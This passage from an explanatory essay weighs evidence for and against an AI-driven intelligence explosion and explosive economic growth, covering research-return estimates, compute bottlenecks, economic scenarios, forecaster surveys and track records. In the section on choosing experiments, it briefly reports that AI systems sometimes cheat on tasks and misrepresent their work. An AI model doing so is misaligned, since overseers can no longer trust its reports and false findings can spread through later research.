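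Chan and colleagues take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), whose title suggests that Ho and Whitfill have limited confidence in them. They estimated r for three subfields of AI research, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third interval lies entirely above the threshold of 1.

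Even these intervals leave out several sources of error. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in the field. This count misses unpublished work inside companies and advances borrowed from neighbouring fields. If real effort grew twice as fast as the number of authors, an r measured at 1.4 would actually be 0.7.

The estimates also measure training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level. The size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how much computation it takes to run a model. Chan and colleagues assume that a more capable model adds research labour in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, which they admit is questionable. The true increase could be smaller, because a model that is twice as efficient to train might be only slightly more useful as a researcher. It could also be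 larger, because one brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

Other omissions suggest that r is higher than estimated. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out later training and better tools for AI agents, which have produced much of the recent progress.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimated a range of outcomes given this uncertainty. They let r start anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 and fall as software approaches its physical limits. They also allowed for an immediate jump in the pace of progress when AI takes over the research. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

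These odds are less dramatic than the tenfold speed-up suggests, mainly because Chan and colleagues hold r constant. In another respect their calculation is cautious, because it starts from today's pace, whereas a company that replaced thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions would presumably see some gain at once.

### Not enough chips for experiments

The most serious objection is that AI research requires computing power as well as ideas. A company can run as many copies of its AI systems as its chips allow, but the copies all have to test their ideas on those same chips.

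How much this matters depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between them. The table shows how total research input changes when labour grows and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, assuming the two are equally important at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 10 times the labour | Research input with 100 times the labour |
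|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | 36 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model gave about 2.6 and the other roughly zero, as shown in the top and bottom rows of the table.

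The two versions differ in what they count as an experiment. The version that gives 2.6 uses total computing power. The other measures computing power relative to the size of the largest training runs, on the assumption that only experiments near that size are informative. Suppose a company triples its computing power while its largest training runs also need three times as much. It can then do three times as many experiments by the first measure, but no more than before by the second. The data cover only four companies over ten years, which is too little to decide between the two versions.

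Better algorithms don't automatically solve the problem. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, each experiment needs less compute, but the company will probably use the freed compute to train a more capable model, and experiments must then grow with the model to stay informative. However, researchers already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and they might get better at it, which would reduce the number of large experiments they need. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open.

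Whether r is above 1 could easily depend on how much research input grows when labour grows but computing power does not. The historical estimates come from years in which both grew together, but in an explosion driven by software alone, only labour grows. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour on a fixed stock of chips raises research input by only 46 percent. Applying that to the averages that Chan and colleagues use lowers λ from 1.40 to 0.77 and leaves β at 1.01, so r drops from 1.39 to 0.76 and the loop would slow down instead of speeding up. For r to stay above 1, labour's exponent in the formula would have to be more than about 0.72, and nobody has measured that exponent well.

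A company could narrow this down by giving similar teams of AI researchers the same problem but very different amounts of computing power, and measuring how much less the teams with little computing power achieve.

In practice, the supply of chips will also grow. Kwa notes that computing power has been tripling every year, which by the same formula raises research input by about 64 percent a year even without more labour. AI progress could therefore keep accelerating for some years with r below 1, but only with continued investment.

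### Gains that appear only at scale

Some past gains credited to better software depended on using more computation. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of that period on small models. Even after adding other innovations from the literature, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Testing at several sizes, they found that much of the rest came from the switch to the Transformer, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation.

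Much of this progress therefore depended on companies buying more chips, so r was lower than it seemed. Even a modest correction could matter. If a third of the measured doublings in efficiency depended on larger training runs, an r of 1.39 would fall below 1, to 0.93.

The objection is weaker for a company that already has enormous data centres, because it can immediately use a method that helps only at large scale, without adding chips. By not expanding, it would miss only the extra advantage that such methods gain at still larger scales. Small-scale tests of pretraining methods also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, which has become a larger part of AI development since 2023.

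### Millions of researchers, or faster ones?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce from the amount of text that AI systems can generate. OpenAI has enough chips to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a human researcher up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way.

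A workforce of 20 million would not do 20 million times as much as one researcher. Trammell argues that research can't absorb unlimited numbers of people at once. His argument applies here because the largest AI companies have only thousands of researchers, and no human field has ever had 20 million. Chan and colleagues concede that economists have checked the standard equations only against growth of a few percent a year, and that the equations might fail for such a large workforce.

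This objection applies less to Cotra's estimate because the estimate concerns speed. A tenfold speed-up in Cotra's sense means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one day, which hiring ten times as many people would not achieve. AI can provide some of this speed-up because it reads and writes much faster than people do, but it still has to wait for results. The longest training runs take three months or more. If progress became ten times faster, the field would advance during a three-month run as much as it now does in two and a half years, and the model would be outdated before it was finished. Companies could repeatedly improve existing models instead of training new ones, which would shorten what Ord calls the generation time, but nobody knows how far that can go.

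### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that even a fully automated loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If strength corresponds to r, his estimate implies an r of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, compared with the average of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use.

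A shortage of chips can't explain a gap that large. Correcting for fixed computing power lowered r to 0.76, and r would need to be only 1.3 times higher to reach the threshold. An r of 0.2 requires a further assumption, either that research effort has contributed much less to AI progress than the historical estimates imply, or that better software adds much less research labour. Naam makes arguments of both kinds. He says that real AI research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, and that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Chan and colleagues assume instead that research labour grows in direct proportion to software efficiency.

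The proportionality assumption is probably the most important one in the dispute, and it looks too generous for some gains and too strict for others. If a company halves the cost of running a model, it can run twice as many copies, so proportionality is reasonable if we ignore duplicated work. If it instead makes a model that scores somewhat higher on a mathematics test, the effect on research might be anywhere from zero to large.

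Naam also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, weakens the case that progress has not sped up at all. It doesn't refute his main estimate, because AI assistance can double the pace of research even if r is well below 1. In that case, the speedup would fade unless companies kept adding chips or handing more tasks to AI. Naam's estimate would be hard to defend if progress kept accelerating at a company whose computing power had stopped growing.

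### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If chips are scarce, research progress depends heavily on choosing good experiments, and engineering benchmarks are a poor measure of that skill. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced the results of research papers about 20 percent of the time on one benchmark in 2024, and had practically mastered it fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which result to look for.

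By 2025, AI systems had shown some ability to judge research ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers had performed better. On ideas about language processing, a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 with access to earlier papers was right 64 percent of the time. Human experts were right 49 percent of the time, and ordinary models from that period, such as o3, also did no better than chance.

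Chan and colleagues cite some evidence of the same ability within a project. Anthropic reported that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which next steps are worth taking. But Kwa notes that in April 2026 Anthropic still described the acceleration from AI as concentrated in engineering, not research judgement.

Choosing experiments better would partly make up for scarce chips. Getting the same results from half the computing power would be like having twice as many chips for experiments, which by Greenblatt's formula would make research about 37 percent faster. But choosing well among small experiments doesn't guarantee good judgement about a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and can't easily be repeated.

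Chan and colleagues describe an automated AI system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops often have lower standards than the main conference, so this result shows that such a system can produce acceptable work, but not that it can advance the field.

Reliability is a further problem. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Human reviewers can catch some of this. In a fully automated laboratory, AI systems would decide which findings to build on, and any false result they accepted would carry over into the next round of research.

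## Economic projections, expert surveys and track records

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over roughly the next decade range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. If growth without AI were 2 percent a year, the lowest forecast would leave the economy 0.7 percent larger after ten years than it would be without AI, and the highest would leave it about 13 times as large. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compiles these forecasts and the assumptions behind them. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), almost all the economists in the compendium expect AI to add less than 3 points a year, while "AI Insiders" expect much more. The exceptions include the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who modelled a scenario in which AI can do all work within 20 years and growth reaches about 18 percent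 a year.

### How the accounts become numbers

The lowest figure comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied a few estimates together in 2024. He estimated that AI could help with 20 percent of American work tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Labour costs on these tasks would fall by 27 percent. After allowing for costs other than labour, productivity would rise by 0.71 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percent a year.

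MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu with different inputs. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his. Economists had little data on any of the inputs in 2024, so the formula could support either number.

Aghion and Bunel also made forecasts by comparing AI with earlier technological waves. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched electricity's effect in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched computing's effect in the United States around 2000. Goldman Sachs forecast 1.5 points and also compared AI with the electric motor and the personal computer. These comparisons assume that AI's effect will be about as large as those of earlier technologies, so they can't be evidence that it will be.

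The highest figure comes from GATE, a model from Epoch AI that includes the feedback loop of the accelerating account. Spending on computing power makes AI more capable, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Epoch AI found that growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI had automated 30 percent of useful tasks, but growth above 30 percent required automating 50 to 70 percent of them. The model assumes that society invests as much as the expected growth justifies. For 2025 that meant about $25 trillion, some 60 times what the four largest American AI investors spent on all their capital projects that year. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, does not himself expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

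### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculated what would happen to the American economy by 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI. They assigned no probabilities to these scenarios. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes Claude. The table shows the main inputs and the result. The row for 2028 comes from the curves they assumed between mid-2026 and 2030.

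| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks that AI affects, 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks, 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all work, start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| AI's share of all work, 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cost where AI does the work, 2030 | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers instead of helping them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
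| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The effect on productivity is roughly a product of four numbers:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × how often AI does them × saving on each

Labour's share of income is 0.6, and the savings, measured as logarithms, are 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.80 in the extreme one. The gain is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.7 percent, in the modest scenario and 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80, or about 14 percent, in the extreme one. No input is more than three times as high in the extreme scenario, but the product is 20 times as high. Automation also makes investment more profitable, and the additional capital accounts for much of the remaining increase in output.

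Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2 percent a year. By 2030, AI adds less than half a percentage point to that rate in the modest scenario but raises it to 15 percent in the extreme one. Growth gets that high because the first two inputs in the table follow S-curves, which are both steep at the end of the decade in the extreme scenario. AI's share of all work starts at 1.4 percent in mid-2026, reaches about 17 percent at the start of 2029 and hits 30 percent a year later. This pace can't continue for long, because AI affects only cognitive work in the model, which is 62 percent of the total.

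Faster research contributes almost nothing to these results because physical tasks still hold it back. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Discoveries in the model also don't improve AI itself, because Korinek and colleagues include any gains from AI improving AI in the savings they assume. An intelligence explosion would make the extreme scenario's inputs more likely, but the scenarios provide no evidence about whether to expect one.

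Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing. GDP will do little to distinguish the scenarios in that period, because its paths hardly diverge before 2028. AI's share of work should differ sooner, as the table shows. But the starting figure of 1.4 percent is partly based on Claude usage as a proxy for all AI use, so measurement errors could easily hide the difference between 2.2 and 3.9 percent.

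### An explosion in capability without one in growth

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, deny only that it will soon cause an economic explosion. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be about twice the recent rate. They accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory, but argue that it would require all of the following:

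1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
3. Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the economy's value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second condition fails if spending moves to goods and services that still need people or scarce materials. Coey (2026) notes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that these weak links lead economists to write papers in which output is just 4 percent higher by 2040.

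A list of necessary conditions can make an outcome seem less likely than it is. Five independent conditions that each had a 70 percent chance of holding would all hold only 17 percent of the time. But these conditions are related, since AI good enough to automate research would probably also automate much other work. The fifth condition may not be necessary for a short boom, because Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with hardly any contribution from research. It would matter more for sustaining that growth rate for decades.

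Moll and Imas also recommend forecasting how rich people will be before forecasting a growth rate. If income multiplies by M over 15 years, annual growth is M^(1/15) − 1. A tenfold increase therefore requires growth of 16.6 percent a year, since 10^(1/15) is 1.166. The third column below gives the annual growth needed over the last ten years to reach the same income if growth stays at 2 percent for the first five.

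| Income after 15 years | Steady annual growth | Growth needed in years 6–15 after a slow start | Income after 30 years of steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.7% | 6.1% | 4 times |
| 3 times | 7.6% | 10.5% | 9 times |
| 5 times | 11.3% | 16.3% | 25 times |
| 10 times | 16.6% | 24.7% | 100 times |

Converting growth rates into income levels is a good check on careless forecasts, because growth of 16.6 percent a year sounds much less extreme than the hundredfold rise in income it produces over 30 years. It is weaker as an argument that such growth won't happen, because people judge which incomes are plausible from experience of economies limited by human labour, and the disagreement is about whether that limit will disappear.

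Moll and Andrew Ho have also bet $240,000 against fast growth, while William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have bet $60,000 on it. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession does not count.

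At those odds, the fast-growth side should expect to profit if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, so its members can take the bet without thinking such growth is likely. They may want a higher chance than that, though, because money would be worth less to them in a much richer world. The bet also doesn't fully test the essay, since growth of 12 percent would contradict what Moll and Imas wrote, but Moll would still win.

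### Why debate has changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. Participants then read one another's arguments. To encourage each side to understand the other, the institute rewarded clear explanations and accurate guesses about the other group's forecasts. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the AI experts' was still 25 percent.

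The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise in which 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either.

The Asterisk article, by a sceptic of explosive growth who has debated it for years, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen even if everyone reasons well. Suppose both groups see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who started at 5 percent should move to 9.5 percent, and someone who started at 25 percent should move to 40 percent. The evidence would have to be about 20 times as likely to bring the first person to even odds, and that same evidence would take the second person to 87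 percent. This doesn't explain why the superforecasters moved further away, unless they took the weakness of the other side's case as evidence against it.

People's starting beliefs depend partly on which period of history they consider relevant. In *The Great Inflection?*, an earlier debate in Asterisk, one side warned that a growth model becomes less reliable the further it is applied from the conditions it was designed to explain. Tamay Besiroglu answered that acceleration is something of a historical norm, because growth sped up with farming and again with industry. Growth rose far above all precedent at least once in the past ten thousand years, but never in the past 120 years of American data. Because the early data are poor, people who start from one period have difficulty persuading those who start from the other.

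The gap between professions may be narrower than published forecasts suggest. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters and 401 members of the public answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The paper reports that the median forecast for growth by 2030 was 2.5 percent a year in every group, including AI company employees. The insiders who publish dramatic forecasts may therefore not be typical of their colleagues.

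The economists expected AI to keep improving. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that they gave an average 61 percent chance to scenarios in which AI starts doing tasks on its own that take skilled people days. Leading systems could already do this in some kinds of software work by late 2026. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected growth of only around 4 percent. Karger and colleagues found that the forecasters disagreed mainly about AI's effect on the economy and less about how fast AI would improve.

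### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts AI capabilities rather than economic output. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

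The main new evidence for Lifland and colleagues was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that progress was about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI (about 2^0.8), then estimate the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in choosing research directions in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
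| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 2-fold to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. If AI caused 80 percent of that smaller acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3-fold, and the November forecast would lose much of its basis.

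Another weakness of the February date is that even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than 4 percent of runs had a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. The world may be on one of those unlikely paths, or the model's equations may be wrong, which would make the remaining runs a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but could not firmly conclude which ones mattered.

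The group's methods and dates have changed several times in a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then stopped relying on METR's time horizon alone, partly because nobody knew how long a horizon such a system would need. Frequent revisions are reasonable when evidence arrives this quickly, but they suggest that the November dates could soon change again.

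### Track records

Kokotajlo's group has the most detailed record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but against numbers they had published in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, reads like a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027* and is not a neutral judge.

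Many other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters on average gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' views on AI capability, but a weaker reason to reject their growth forecast, which also depends on how quickly firms and households adopt AI.

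Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, which seemed far too early to many experts and now looks quite possible. His wider record is mixed. He judged 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 correct, but volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half correct. Computing became cheaper much more slowly than he projected, and AI developers made up some of the difference by spending far more on chips. His date could therefore turn out to be right even though the trend he based it on was wrong.

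Long-wave theorists have made few predictions precise enough to score. The golden age that Perez expected has not arrived, but her theory sets no deadline. For the 2020s, followers of the theory variously expect an overdue golden age, a continuing downswing or the start of a sixth wave. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Bivens reports that American growth averaged 2.4 percent a year from late 2019 to late 2024 and 2.2 percent over the following year. These rates don't clearly favour any of the three expectations.

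Acemoglu's forecast runs until about 2034, so it is also too early to score. Korinek and colleagues' starting figure implies that AI already did 1.4 percent of American work in mid-2026, nearly a third of the 4.6 percent that Acemoglu expected to be affected within a decade. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 1.4 percent includes work in which AI only helps a person. In August 2026, Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that there wasn't much evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. If his 2024 estimate proves too low, the reason may be its inputs, since Aghion and Bunel got a much higher number from the same formula.

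Forecasts of explosive growth have not come true so far either. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) quotes Mohammad Bavarian's expectation that American growth could rise above 20 percent within ten years. Four years have passed without a noticeable change, although a steep rise could still come before 2032. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same post that electricity and mass consumption created an entirely different world in the fifty years after 1870, but that he knew of no extreme growth figures from that period. Harford (2025) argues in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that a technological optimist in the late 1960s could sensibly have predicted that growth would double, and would have been wrong.

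Economists who expect about 2 percent growth have the best record on output, because American growth has stayed near its long-run trend for more than a century. Simply assuming that the trend would continue would have worked equally well, but that method can never predict a break in the trend. Von Foerster's population formula also had a good record for about thirty years, until birth rates fell.
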